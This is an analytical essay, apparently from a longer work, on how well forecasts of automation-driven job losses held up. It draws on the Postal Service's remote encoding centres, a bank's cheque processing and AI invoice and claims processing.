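Driverless trucks have replaced too few drivers for anyone to score most of the forecasts about them. Machine reading is much older, and in one case the job losses are almost complete. The US Postal Service had offices where clerks read the addresses its machines couldn't. About 32,000 people worked in these offices in the late 1990s, and about 730 in April 2024.

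### How a letter with an unreadable address gets its barcode

Postal machines sort letters by barcode. Large mailers print their own barcodes to get cheaper postage, but on most other letters the Postal Service has to add one based on the address. In 1982 it began installing optical character readers, which scan the address and spray a barcode on the envelope. Early models could read much of the printed mail but not handwriting. GAO's *Postal Service* (1995), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that they rejected about half of the letters that reached them.

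In the early 1990s the Postal Service began sending pictures of the rejected letters to remote encoding centres. A clerk there, called a keyer, looks at the picture on a screen and types enough of the address for a computer to work out the barcode. The result goes back to the sorting plant, where a machine matches it to the right envelope and prints the barcode. A second 1995 report titled *Postal Service*, from GAO, put the keyers' speed at about 750 images an hour, or just under five seconds each.

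Keying cost about $28 per 1,000 images. In a later press release, USPS put the cost of sorting 1,000 letters at more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine. It was therefore worth paying someone to read the address so that machines could do the rest of the sorting.

In 1996 the Postal Service added software that could read handwriting. It ran on a machine called a remote computer reader, which processed each image the first scanner had rejected before a keyer saw it. This machine had more time to work on each image than the first scanner did. *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*, by Srihari and Setlur, describes the system, which their group at the University at Buffalo helped develop. Addresses are easier to read than most handwriting because they have a fixed layout and the software can check its reading against a database of real addresses. If it can read the postcode, the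 house number and half the street name, only one address may fit.

### Read rates, centres and staff

| Year | What machines could read | Images keyed per year | Centres | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Under 2% of handwritten addresses | 24 billion | 55 | 32,000 |
| 1999 | 53% of handwritten addresses | not known | 55, before the first closures | 30,200 |
| 2003 | About 80% of handwritten addresses | 6 billion | 20 | 11,000 |
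| 2007 | not known | not known | 8 | about 5,800 |
| 2015 | 99% of letters, 80% of packages | 2 billion | 1 | over 1,600 |
| 2024 | 99% of addresses | about 840 million | 1 | over 730 |

The figures for 1997 and 2003 come from a Postal Service paper, *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* (2003), which gives peak numbers of images and staff without a year. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) reports a lower total of 19 billion images for 1997. The staff numbers for 1999 and 2007 are from an audit by the Postal Service's inspector general, *Assessment of the Remote Encoding Center Network Consolidation Process* (2008). The latest figures are from USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024).

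USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* (2009) says that machines read 2 per cent of handwritten addresses in the early days and 95 per cent of mail in 2009. Most mail has a printed address, so this comparison exaggerates the progress on handwriting.

### What a forecaster could have predicted

This was close to an ideal case for the method. The residual task was a single act, and the keyers did little else. The Postal Service also measured performance on real mail, whereas the organisers of the robot-picking contests chose the items beforehand. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* describes a proposed test on a million handwritten images from at least 120 of the 251 sites that had remote computer readers. The test would measure the share of addresses the software could encode and how often it got them wrong.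 The Postal Service paid suppliers according to how much they improved these two figures, so it had good reason to measure both carefully.

Even so, a forecast made in 1995 would probably have been wrong. The Postal Service had planned the centres as a stopgap until machines could read the mail. By early 1995, according to GAO, it believed no major breakthrough in character recognition was imminent and expected to rely on keyers for much longer. In September GAO reported that the Postal Service no longer had a date for phasing them out, and estimated that the work would need the equivalent of at least 17,000 full-time operators.

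That was a good estimate of the peak workload. At 750 images an hour, 24 billion images take 32 million hours of work, or about 18,000 full-time jobs. The Postal Service employed 32,000 people because many of them worked part-time. But the peak didn't last, and the first centre closed in September 1999, four years after GAO's report.

Extrapolation would not have helped much in 1997 either, since the read rate for handwriting was still under 2 per cent but reached 53 per cent two years later. The Postal Service was aiming for 80 per cent by 2001 and had signed an upgrade contract worth up to $153.8 million, with bonuses for read rates above 75 per cent (Mayer, 1999, *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*).

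From then on the method would have worked well. A rise in the read rate from 53 to 80 per cent would cut the unread share from 47 to 20 per cent, and a forecaster who cut the 30,200 jobs in the same proportion would have predicted about 12,900. In early 2003, when the read rate was about 80 per cent, the centres had 11,000 staff. The calculation is crude, since keyers also handled badly printed addresses, and some of the accuracy is probably luck. The date may also have been up to two years too early. The forecast would still have been much better than any of the robotaxi forecasts that gave a date and depended on an undemonstrated ability.

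One reason is that nobody had to guess when machines would match people. Each letter, like each warehouse pick, can be handled separately, so jobs disappeared as the read rate rose, long before machines could read everything a keyer could.

The time needed for each exception also changed little. In 2015 a keyer processed about 6,500 images a day, or roughly 810 an hour over an eight-hour shift, compared with 750 an hour in 1995. The remaining addresses were probably harder, but USPS's *Chapter 2* explains that the computer often passed on the parts of the address it had read, so the keyer had less to type. Total keying time therefore fell roughly in line with the number of images.

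Predicting when the last job would go was harder. The Salt Lake City centre opened in 1994 with an expected life of ten years, and it was still open in 2024. John Rapp, a Postal Service vice-president, was more cautious in 1999, telling Mayer that more centres would close but that they might never become obsolete, because there could always be some mail that computers couldn't read.

The Postal Service's forecasts for the whole workflow were much less accurate. It had predicted that automation would save 84,000 to 100,000 work-years by 1995, including an outright cut of more than 40,000. GAO found that work-years rose instead. Machines were barcoding fewer letters than planned, and many mail carriers didn't trust the new equipment. Carriers re-sorted the letters by hand on about a third of the routes that received them machine-sorted.

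### Better reading or less mail

The number of images that reach keyers depends on both the amount of mail and the read rate:

$$K = V(1-r)$$

where $K$ is the number of images keyed, $V$ is the number the computers try to read, and $r$ is the share they read successfully. Srihari and Setlur report that $r$ rose from 35 per cent in 1996 to 90 per cent in 2004, while $K$ fell from 24 billion images a year to 6 billion. The unread share fell from 65 per cent to 10. If $V$ had stayed the same, the keyers would have had 3.7 billion images left.

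Better reading was therefore enough to explain the entire fall, and keyers would have lost even more work if the Postal Service hadn't given them new kinds of mail. The centres began keying addresses on large envelopes in 2002 and on parcels in 2004, and also took on change-of-address forms and mail that needed forwarding. A forecaster who tracked only handwritten letters would have missed this work.

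Total mail was still growing at the time. It rose from 177 billion pieces in 1994 to nearly 203 billion in 2002, and USPS's *Chapter 1 Compliance with Statutory Policies* gives a record 213 billion for 2006. By the end of 2007, the centres had lost about 26,000 of the 31,000 jobs they would lose between their employment peak and 2024.

Total mail volume may not show a decline in handwritten letters, because much of it is advertising. Large mailers also barcoded more of their own letters, which left less work for both the Postal Service's optical readers and its keyers. GAO noted that because mailers barcoded the easy letters, the optical readers were left with harder ones and performed worse than the Postal Service had expected.

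Falling volume became more important after 2007. USPS's *Wichita Falls Mail Processing Operations Moving To Fort Worth* (2011) reports that total mail fell to 170 billion pieces in 2010, 20 per cent below the record. If jobs fell in proportion to mail volume, that drop would account for fewer than 1,200 of the 4,200 jobs lost between 2007 and 2015. The true number is probably higher because people were sending fewer handwritten letters, but nobody seems to have published a count of those letters.

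The cause of the losses since 2015 is less clear. The read rate for letters was about 99 per cent in both 2015 and 2024, yet the number of images fell by more than half. This could be because people sent fewer letters, or because machines got better at reading packages, a fifth of which they could not read in 2015. Rounding can also obscure a large change in work, since a rise in the read rate from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent halves the keying.

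The same problem affects comparisons between places. CBS News' *When the USPS can’t decipher bad handwriting* reports that about 75,000 of the three million letters passing through Utah's distribution centre each day need a person to read them. That is 2.5 per cent, only 1.5 percentage points above the national figure of 1 per cent, but it requires two and a half times as much keying for the same volume of mail.

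If falling volume caused half of the job losses after 2007, it would account for about 2,500 jobs, or 8 per cent of the total decline since the peak. Better machine reading probably explains around nine tenths of that decline.

### What happened to the keyers

Paid work fell by less than the number of staff did. Between 1999 and 2007 staff numbers fell by 81 per cent, but the centres' operating costs fell by only 41 per cent, according to USPS OIG. Cost per employee tripled, from about $13,500 to $41,000 a year. Pay rises can't explain all of that, so the remaining staff were probably working longer hours on average.

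The Postal Service had hired with the expected cuts in mind. In 1993 it agreed with the American Postal Workers Union that temporary employees would do up to 70 per cent of the keying. They started at $9.74 an hour with few benefits, while permanent staff started at $11.44 with health insurance and a pension. The inspector general later listed the large share of temporary workers as one reason the closures had gone smoothly.

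Most of the people who lost their jobs were therefore temporary workers. When Glendale closed, the Postal Service planned to move its 227 permanent employees to other posts and offer its 500 temporary employees help finding new jobs. The second-last centre, in Wichita, Kansas, had 797 staff. KMAN's *Postal Service Closing Encoding Center* (2013) reported that 380 of them would lose their jobs and the others would move elsewhere in the Postal Service. The union later negotiated a customer care centre on the same site, with 251 higher-graded jobs, according to APWU's *Clerk Craft Negotiates New Customer Care Center* (2014).

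### The same software in two departments of a bank

Banks had a similar problem with cheques. Machines could already read the account number, but someone had to type in the amount. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied one of the twenty largest American banks, which they called Cabot Bank. In 1994, the bank automated part of this work by photographing cheques as they passed through the sorting machine and using software to read the amounts. The economists interviewed staff and managers and watched the work in two departments.

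Downstairs, the deposit department handled 2.8 million cheques a day. Before the change, workers called proof machine operators did every step. They removed staples, typed in the amounts, checked that each deposit added up and tracked down any errors. One reason for giving all this to the same person was probably that passing paper cheques between people took time. Once everyone could see the images on a screen, the bank split the work into narrower jobs:

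| Task | Workers per million cheques, 1988 | Workers per million cheques, 1998 | Hourly pay, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing staples and facing cheques the same way | | 16 | $9.51 |
| Typing in clear amounts | | Software | |
| Typing in unclear amounts | | 15 | $10 plus bonuses |
| Finding errors in deposits | | 22 | $11.00 |
| All tasks | 67 | 53 | |

In 1988 the operators earned an average of $10.03 an hour in 1998 dollars. Ten years later the best keyers earned $13.50, because the bank paid a bonus for speed, which the computer could measure. But the bank needed fewer keyers per million cheques as the software improved.

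By 1999 the software read 57 per cent of cheques, yet the department needed only 21 per cent fewer workers per million cheques. Even perfect software would have eliminated only the 15 remaining keyers, leaving 38 of the original 67 workers to remove staples and find errors. The read rate was a good guide to jobs in the postal centres, where almost all the work was keying, but in the cheque department it applied to only part of the work.

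The bank also had some control over the read rate. Finding and correcting a misread amount later cost more than having a keyer type the amount in the first place, so the bank adjusted how readily the software rejected a cheque, looking for the setting with the lowest total cost. Another bank could have reported a higher read rate with the same software by accepting more mistakes.

Upstairs, another department dealt with cheques that needed individual attention, such as those that overdrew an account, those a customer had asked to stop, and large ones whose signatures someone had to verify. The bank called these exceptions, but clerks would have had to deal with most of them even if the software had read every cheque correctly.

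In 1994 it took 650 clerks to handle 65,000 of these cases a day. About 424 worked on overdrafts, 98 on stopped payments and 98 on signatures, while 30 carried cheques from one clerk to another. Three clerks might separately search a box for the same piece of paper. The manager wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs", and asked the clerks what they would change. They suggested that one person handle all the problems with a customer's account.

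The bank made this change before the images were available. By the end of 1995 the department needed only 530 clerks for the same work, and a year after the images arrived it needed 470. Two thirds of the reduction therefore came from reorganising the work. A forecaster who tracked only the technology would have missed that part of the reduction. The economists suspect, however, that the prospect of the images helped persuade managers to reorganise.

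Average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour, adjusted for inflation. The $10.64 figure leaves out the better-paid fifth of the staff, so the actual rise was probably smaller. Clerks received 80 hours of training, and managers began to favour applicants with college degrees. The changes in pay and staffing fit Autor and Thompson's later argument about expertise. But the technology didn't make this outcome inevitable, since some other banks installed the same kind of system and kept the narrow jobs.

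Neither department laid anyone off. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), an account of the study for general readers, explains that acquisitions had increased the number of cheques from 1 million a day in 1988 to 2.8 million. Deposit staff rose from 67 to 148, even though the bank needed fewer of them per million cheques. Upstairs, 30 per cent of the clerks left every year, so the bank could eliminate 180 posts by not replacing those who left.

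### When the cheques disappeared

At the time, the Federal Reserve expected the number of cheques in the United States to grow by 1 per cent a year for the next 15 years. Autor and colleagues thought the main threats to the remaining deposit jobs were better software, cheaper labour abroad and changes to the rules requiring banks to send paper cheques back to each other. Congress changed those rules, and from 2004 banks could exchange images instead, which removed much of the work of packing and transporting paper.

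But the number of cheques Americans wrote also fell by roughly three quarters, from about 42 billion in 2000 to about 11 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's later counts. Employers paid wages directly into bank accounts, shoppers used debit cards, and households paid bills online. These payments start out as electronic data, so nobody has to read an amount, remove a staple or check a deposit slip.

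A fall in the number of cheques could reduce jobs in the deposit department much more than better software would. If the software had learned to read every cheque in 1998, the bank would have needed 42 fewer keyers. If the software had never improved but the number of cheques had fallen by three quarters, the bank would have needed 111 fewer workers, because the people who prepared cheques and found errors would also have had less to do.

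GAO had warned of the same danger for the post in 1995, pointing out that the business mail best suited to automation was also the most likely to move to e-mail. Most of the jobs in the encoding centres had gone before total mail volume began to fall.

The work of the clerks upstairs at Cabot Bank also depended on cheques, though reading software could not have done it. A card payment has no cheque to stop and no signature to compare with one on file. Some of the clerks may have moved to disputed card payments or online fraud, where knowing how to sort out a customer's whole account would still be useful.

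## Invoices, claims and forms read by AI

Cheques went out of use before software could read all of them, but businesses still send each other invoices, insurance claims and forms. The software at Cabot Bank had to read only one number from each cheque, while an invoice might have twenty fields, such as the supplier's name, the order number, the prices and the tax. Every supplier also lays these out differently. Current AI models can find and copy most of the fields without special training, but someone still has to decide whether the company should pay.

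### One invoice from receipt to payment

Suppose a company orders 100 office chairs at $80 each. The supplier delivers them and e-mails an invoice for $8,000, but the warehouse rejects four chairs as damaged. Before paying, the accounts department has to compare the invoice with the order and the warehouse's record of what it accepted, which accountants call three-way matching. The department should find that the invoice is $320 too high. Someone then has to settle the difference with the supplier and get the corrected amount approved.

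| Step | Older software | Current AI models | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Collects files from a mailbox | Sort messages by content | Very little |
| Reading | Recognises characters, finds fields by template | Find fields in unfamiliar layouts | Checking doubtful values |
| Matching | Compares numbers already in a database | Also match names and items worded differently | Unclear cases |
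| Resolving a mismatch | Puts the invoice in a queue | Suggest a cause and draft a message | Agreeing a correction |
| Approval | Forwards the invoice to a manager | Prepare a recommendation | Taking responsibility |
| Payment | Pays on the due date | Look for signs of fraud | Releasing large sums |

Reading the text used to be the weak step in automated document processing. The character recognition engine in *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025) got 92 to 95 per cent of characters right. At 95 per cent, if errors are independent, an eight-digit invoice number comes out right about two times in three. In this small study, adding trained models and arithmetic checks cut the need for human intervention by 80 per cent.

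Once the data is in a system, simple rules can handle much of the work. *Optimizing Structured Data Processing through Robotic Process Automation* (2024) tested software robots, programs that copy and compare data by following fixed instructions. People's accuracy ranged from 98 per cent on the first task to 80 per cent on the fifth, while the robot made no mistakes on the first. Human-level accuracy in this kind of work can therefore be well below perfect.

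AI agents can now attempt the later steps too. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) describes one that extracts the data, compares the three records, writes a note about any mismatch and proposes what to do. The agent can't release payments above a set limit or change the company's supplier records. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for reading, matching, tax codes, disputes and fraud. Both papers describe what the agents should do, so a forecaster also needs test results.

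### Tests of reading and tests of whole tasks

The best systems have almost no room left to improve on the older reading tests. One of these tests, DocVQA, has 50,000 questions, such as what total a form shows, about more than 12,000 document images, according to LLM Stats. The best open model on the site's list in June 2026 scored 97.1 per cent. LandingAI's *Answer 99.16% of DocVQA Without Images in QA* estimates that people score 96 to 98 per cent and notes that a model had already reached 97.25 per cent by October 2024. LandingAI sells document-reading software, and its 99.16 per cent score comes from a different set of questions.

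OmniDocBench is harder because the software has to reproduce a whole page. Version 1.6 has 1,651 pages. The overall score is the average of separate scores for text, tables and mathematical formulas (*OvisOCR2 Technical Report*, 2026). OvisOCR2 scored 96.58 in July. By September the best score was TeleOCR's 96.87 (*Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report*, 2026). Several other specialised systems scored only 77 to 85 on a version called Wild-OmniDocBench. Even scores from the numbered versions are comparable only within the same version (*Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report*, 2026).

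Models make more errors on new pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduced PureDocBench, whose 1,475 pages include invoices, medical records and contracts. Its developers generated the pages from scratch, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each page comes in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a "real" version, such as a phone photograph of a printout. TeleOCR scored 87 on the clean pages and 69 on the real ones. The 58 models tested scored an average of 11.6 points lower on the real pages than on the clean ones, and the best model averaged 79.69 across all three versions.

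These scores are an imperfect guide to how well software reads invoices. Formulas count for a third of the total, although few invoices contain any, and the test penalises a wrong word in a footer as well as a wrong price. But the results suggest that software reads the documents customers send less well than a score of 97 on OmniDocBench would suggest.

Other tests give the model a whole office task. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent has to match six invoices against orders and delivery records. While it works, one delivery record changes to show rejected units. When the agent first posts an invoice, the accounting system returns the message "submitted", and the agent has to check the ledger to find out what actually happened.

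*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 bookkeeping tasks at ten invented companies. A typical task required seven files, and accountants wrote the criteria for a correct answer. The best model met 56.4 per cent of the criteria. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed a newer model at 61.8 per cent.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Best result | Room left |
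|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Answer questions about a document | 97–99% | Almost none |
| OmniDocBench v1.6 | Reproduce a page | 96.87 | Little |
| PureDocBench | Reproduce clean and damaged pages | 79.69 | Some |
| APEX-Accounting | Complete a bookkeeping task | 61.8% of criteria | A lot |

Because the accounting scores give partial credit, they overstate how useful the models are to a firm that wants to cut staff. If a model gets 60 per cent of a reconciliation right, an accountant still has to find the other 40 per cent. In July, no model got more than 2.6 per cent of tasks fully right in all eight attempts. The experts had planted contradictions in the files, so ordinary bookkeeping may be easier.

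Benchek and colleagues also labelled failures by the three best models. Faulty reasoning accounted for 59 to 79 per cent of these failures, while failures to find information or follow instructions together made up only about a quarter. A forecaster who watched DocVQA would have been tracking an ability that no longer limited these models much.

Firms can improve on general models by training one for their own work. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports results on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of business operations tasks that are marked as passed only if fully completed. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 35.8 per cent of them, while a specialised model Noeri built from a cheaper open one passed 50.4 per cent. Noeri sells this service, but the result suggests that scores for general models understate what a determined firm could automate.

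### Why accuracy per field overstates automation

The chance of reading a whole document correctly follows the same arithmetic as the chance that machines can do every task in a job. If an invoice has 20 fields and software reads each with 99 per cent accuracy, with independent errors, it will read $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent, of invoices without a mistake. At 95 per cent accuracy per field, that falls to 36 per cent. To read 99 per cent of invoices without a mistake, the software would need about 99.95 per cent accuracy per field.

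Errors aren't independent, since a blurred scan or an unfamiliar layout can spoil several fields at once. In the extreme case, one invoice in a hundred has every field wrong and the other 99 are perfect. The true share of correct invoices therefore probably lies between 82 and 99 per cent, and a firm has to measure it directly.

Even then, the software doesn't show which invoices are wrong. If staff have to check every field of every invoice to find the errors, it saves them typing but very little reading. Errors can also pass unnoticed through later steps. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a reconciliation in which missing values would have left a table that looked valid, so the next program would have run without a warning. A missing invoice number also stops the firm from noticing that it has already paid the bill. An exception rate that counts only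 the cases software passes to people leaves out mistakes like these.

### Choosing when to trust the software

To solve this, the software usually attaches a confidence score to each value. The firm accepts values above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. As with Cabot Bank's cheques, a higher threshold means fewer errors but more checking.

AI models are bad at scoring their own answers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested two fairly small models for the Singapore bank OCBC, using public collections of documents. The models gave a correct value a higher confidence score than a wrong one only 55 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Asking a model the same question five times didn't help much, because it often repeated the same mistake.

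The team built a separate score from other clues. It checks whether the print is legible, whether the value is where similar documents have it, whether the figures make sense, and whether a second model agrees. The team then used documents with known answers to find the lowest threshold that kept errors among the accepted values below a chosen limit. For every 1,000 values extracted from real invoices, the results were roughly these:

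| Error limit for accepted values | Accepted without review | Wrong values accepted, at most | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 281 | 14 | 719 |
| 10% | 494 | 49 | 506 |
| 20% | 665 | 133 | 335 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 10 per cent saves 213 checks but could let through 35 more errors. That is worthwhile only if avoiding about six checks matters more than catching one error. Raising it again to 20 per cent saves another 171 checks but could add 84 errors, so avoiding about two checks would have to matter more than catching one error. Checking a number takes seconds, but recovering a payment sent to the wrong account can take far longer, so a bank would probably want a limit stricter than any of these.

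Jin and colleagues report a straight-through processing rate of 49 per cent, which is the share of individual fields that needed no human review. A whole invoice can skip review only if every field passes. The invoices in their test had about ten fields each, and if each field passed independently 49 per cent of the time, fewer than one invoice in a thousand would need no review. The real share must be higher, because a familiar layout makes every field on the page more likely to pass, but it could still be far below 49 per cent.

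They also describe reading as largely solved, which is hard to reconcile with their own data. On the real invoices, only 52 to 54 per cent of the extracted values matched the official answers. Strict marking of names and addresses may be part of the reason. The models were also weaker than the best available. One, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 13 points below the leading general models on PureDocBench's clean pages. With only 52 per cent of values correct, no more than 57 per cent of them could be accepted at the 10 per cent limit, even with a perfect confidence score, so better reading would still have saved a lot of work.

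### Straight-through rates and staffing

The clearest measured rates of automation come from American health insurance, and they predate current AI by more than a decade. Managed Healthcare Executive cites figures from the insurers' trade association showing that software automatically decided whether and how much to pay on 37 per cent of claims in 2002, 75 per cent in 2009 and 79 per cent in 2011. The share needing a person therefore fell by two thirds between 2002 and 2011.

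By 2011, providers submitted 94 per cent of claims electronically. Most claims therefore no longer had to be read, so better reading software can't explain much of this change. A forecaster who waited for software to understand claim forms would have missed most of it.

*Automating the Audit of Electronic Invoices with a Software Robot* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Chi Mei Medical Center, a hospital in Taiwan, uses a robot to download invoice data from a national platform and compare it with the hospital's own records. The robot runs while the auditors are away, and they now only have to investigate the differences it finds.

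*MADP* (2026) compares three ways of processing 100,000 paper and PDF invoices. Processing them by hand takes 23 full-time staff. Using AI, with people reviewing the 15 per cent of invoices that the system flags, takes seven. Using AI without this review takes four, but accuracy drops from 98.5 to 85 per cent. If accuracy means the share of invoices processed correctly, going from seven staff to four would add 13,500 incorrectly processed invoices.

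The system flags 15 per cent of invoices for people to review, but 30 per cent of the staff remain. Five of the seven remaining staff review flagged invoices, whereas the manual version has 20 people entering and checking data for every invoice. A flagged invoice therefore takes about 1.7 times as long as an average invoice handled manually. The manual and AI-only versions are scenarios, so the comparison is less reliable than a payroll count before and after.

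Insurers' targets can be more modest. Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026) reports that the insurer Hippo designed its new system to handle 30 to 35 per cent more claims with its current staff. If it succeeds, human time per claim will fall by about a quarter. Hippo can reach that target without cutting jobs if it gets more claims.

### What people still do once software can read

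Much of the remaining work arises because information is missing from the document. Half of the American healthcare providers in a 2025 survey named missing or inaccurate data as a main cause of denied claims, and 35 per cent named problems with authorisation (AJMC, 2025). If a form doesn't include the policy number, a model can't read it, and someone has to ask the patient or the clinic for it.

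The paperwork for authorisation is also changing slowly. Insurers often require doctors to get approval before treatment, and Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that only 40 per cent of these requests were fully electronic in 2024, up from 31 per cent in 2022. At that pace, it would take until the late 2030s for nearly all to be electronic.

Disputes also create work, and automation can move that work to a different employer. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that large insurers on the federal marketplace denied an average of 19 per cent of claims from providers in their own networks. An insurer's computer can deny a claim instantly, but according to the survey AJMC reports, 90 per cent of denials need at least some human review before the provider can resubmit the claim. The insurer's straight-through rate doesn't include the time the provider's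 staff spend on that review.

A forged invoice can be legible, so reading it accurately may not expose the fraud. Davis (2026), in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*, reports that AI cannot yet stop insurance fraud. Fraudsters often ask a company to change a supplier's bank details, which is a good reason to keep AI agents from editing supplier records.

The claims leaders in Davis's headline want to keep decisions with people. *The Integrator Advantage* also proposes this, with finance staff remaining accountable for payments and contact with suppliers. This could protect jobs, or it could mean one manager approving hundreds of recommendations an hour. The amount of human work left depends on how carefully the manager has to review each recommendation.

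In a worked example from *TRACE* (2026), an AI agent reads every document correctly but still gets an invoice approval wrong. The agent receives a $45,000 invoice and follows the company's written procedure, which allows standard processing of invoices under $50,000. The procedure is out of date, and the current policy requires the purchasing department to review anything above $25,000. The supplier's record also has a flag calling for this review, but the agent ignores the flag because the procedure doesn't mention it.

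Sometimes nobody has written the rule down. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), AI models have to build a tool that flags suspicious invoices. They aren't given the decision rule or any examples of several kinds of fault, so they have to question the customer to find out what matters. The customer's knowledge resembles the tacit knowledge that Autor, Levy and Murnane thought would protect non-routine work, except that a model can now ask about it.

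Companies could also replace documents with direct data exchange. In *AI is speeding up insurance's paperwork* (Sellers, 2026), the executive Mark Bennett calls AI that reads forms a first step and expects a bigger gain when insurers and brokers exchange data directly. The history of health claims supports this view. Direct exchange would end the checking of misread fields, but people would still have to deal with missing data, disputes and fraud.

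### Data-entry keyers, transcriptionists and claims adjusters

The occupation closest to pure reading and typing has been shrinking for decades. These are the recent official projections for three occupations that work with documents or dictation:

| Occupation | Jobs at the start | Projected jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry keyers, 2024–34 | 141,600 | 104,900 | −26% |
| Data-entry keyers, 2025–35 | 131,800 | 98,200 | −25.5% |
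| Medical transcriptionists, 2024–34 | 43,900 | 41,800 | −4.9% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators, 2024–34 | 356,100 | 337,900 | −5.1% |

The 2024 figures for keyers are official numbers as quoted by Layoff Tracker, and the later ones come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations*. The number of keyers fell by 9,800, or 7 per cent, in the year between the two sets, while the earlier projection implied an average loss of about 3,700 a year. This is weak evidence that losses are accelerating, because it covers only one year and part of the difference may come from revised data. The count also depends on who is classed as a keyer. Data USA counts 287,688 in 2024, twice as many as the Bureau, probably because it relies on surveys in which people describe their own jobs.

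Current AI models have hardly changed the projection for data entry keyers. Zippia quotes an official forecast, made before such models existed, of a 23 per cent fall in jobs between 2018 and 2028, or 2.6 per cent a year. The latest forecast is a fall of 2.9 per cent a year. Jobs had already been disappearing faster than either forecast. Zippia's *Career Outlook for Data Entry Keyers* puts the fall since 2004 at 52 per cent, and its annual average implies that this covers the years to 2020, which works out at about 4.4 per cent a year.

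The site is a weak source, and it refers to "vacancies" where it seems to mean jobs. But if its figure is roughly right, more than half of the jobs that existed in 2004 had disappeared by 2020. Even if AI eliminated every remaining job, it would account for less than half of the total loss. Online forms, which customers fill in themselves, probably caused much of the earlier loss.

Official forecasts did worse on medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recorded notes. The Bureau expected their number to grow by 11 per cent between 2008 and 2018, from about 105,000, but it had fallen below 60,000 by 2016. That drop was about three quarters of the total decline between 2008 and 2024, and it came before current AI models, while speech recognition and electronic records were spreading through hospitals.

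The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects AI transcription to shrink the occupation further, but by only half a per cent a year, a tenth of the average rate of decline since 2008. Its method assumes that technology will change employment at about the historical pace, yet the decline it projects is far slower than the occupation's past decline. Improvements in speech recognition are a good reason to expect a steeper fall.

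Besides reading claims, adjusters investigate losses, negotiate and decide what to pay. The Bureau expects AI to save them time mainly by estimating damage from photographs. For 2018 to 2028, it projected a fall in employment of about 4 per cent in a slightly broader group that included appraisers. Its newest projection is barely different, although AI's ability to read a claim has improved greatly.

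There are some signs of a wider effect. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment grew by 0.8 per cent. These occupations have about 10 million jobs, and would have had about 100,000 more if they had grown at the overall rate. The group includes salespeople and customer service staff as well as office clerks, so the gap can't be attributed to document reading. Employment trends also varied widely within the group, and the number of medical secretaries grew quickly even though AI can do part of their billing and claims work.

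## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Reading postal addresses is the only one of the six cases in which most of the jobs disappeared because machines learned the task that forecasters were watching. Data-entry keyers and cheque staff also lost work, but probably more because customers began filling in online forms and paying by card than because machines learned to read documents. In the other cases, employment has grown or has only just begun to show an effect.

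| Work | Residual task forecasters named | Measure they followed | Did it reflect real work? | What people still did afterwards | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Grasping varied items | Picks per hour, grasp success | Partly. Tests used few items and often let the robot choose | Hard items, repairs, feeding robots | US warehouse jobs rose from 695,400 in 2012 to about 1.84 million in 2026 |
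| Robotaxis | Driving in traffic | Miles between takeovers | Poorly. Companies chose where to test, and commercial trips dropped out | Remote assistance, cleaning, charging, rescue | First signs of less work for drivers, in Los Angeles |
| Long-haul trucks | Motorway driving | Mostly none. Forecasters counted drivers | No | Local driving, loading, inspection | Rose from 1.70 million in 2016 to 2.04 million in 2023 |
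| Postal addresses | Reading handwriting | Share of addresses read | Yes, on live mail | Illegible addresses, some parcels, forwarded mail | Fell from 32,000 to about 730 |
| Cheques | Reading amounts | Share of cheques read | Only for the typing | Removing staples, finding errors | Rose at the bank studied, before the number of cheques collapsed |
| Business documents | Reading forms and invoices | Scores on document tests | Only for the reading | Mismatches, missing information, approval | Data-entry keyers declined, mostly before current AI |

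The robotaxi entry rests on a recent analysis by the data firm Gridwise, which Tidmarsh (2026) reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*. The analysis found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Robotaxis may have displaced some of their work, but fares, demand and the number of drivers may also have changed over the same period.

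Waymo is now big enough that it could plausibly affect drivers' jobs. It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If human drivers complete two trips an hour, that is the work of about 4,500 full-time drivers, though some passengers would not otherwise have taken a taxi.

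### How the forecasts went wrong

Most of the errors made job losses look closer or larger than they were. One error is naming the wrong task as the bottleneck. *The Last Human Gate* tested AI models on reviewing 300 invented company projects for legal, security and other problems. An ordinary program, given the rules and organised facts, passed the test on all 1,700 reviews. A forecaster waiting for AI to judge projects better would therefore have been tracking the wrong ability. In a real company, the harder job would probably be writing down the rules and organising the facts.

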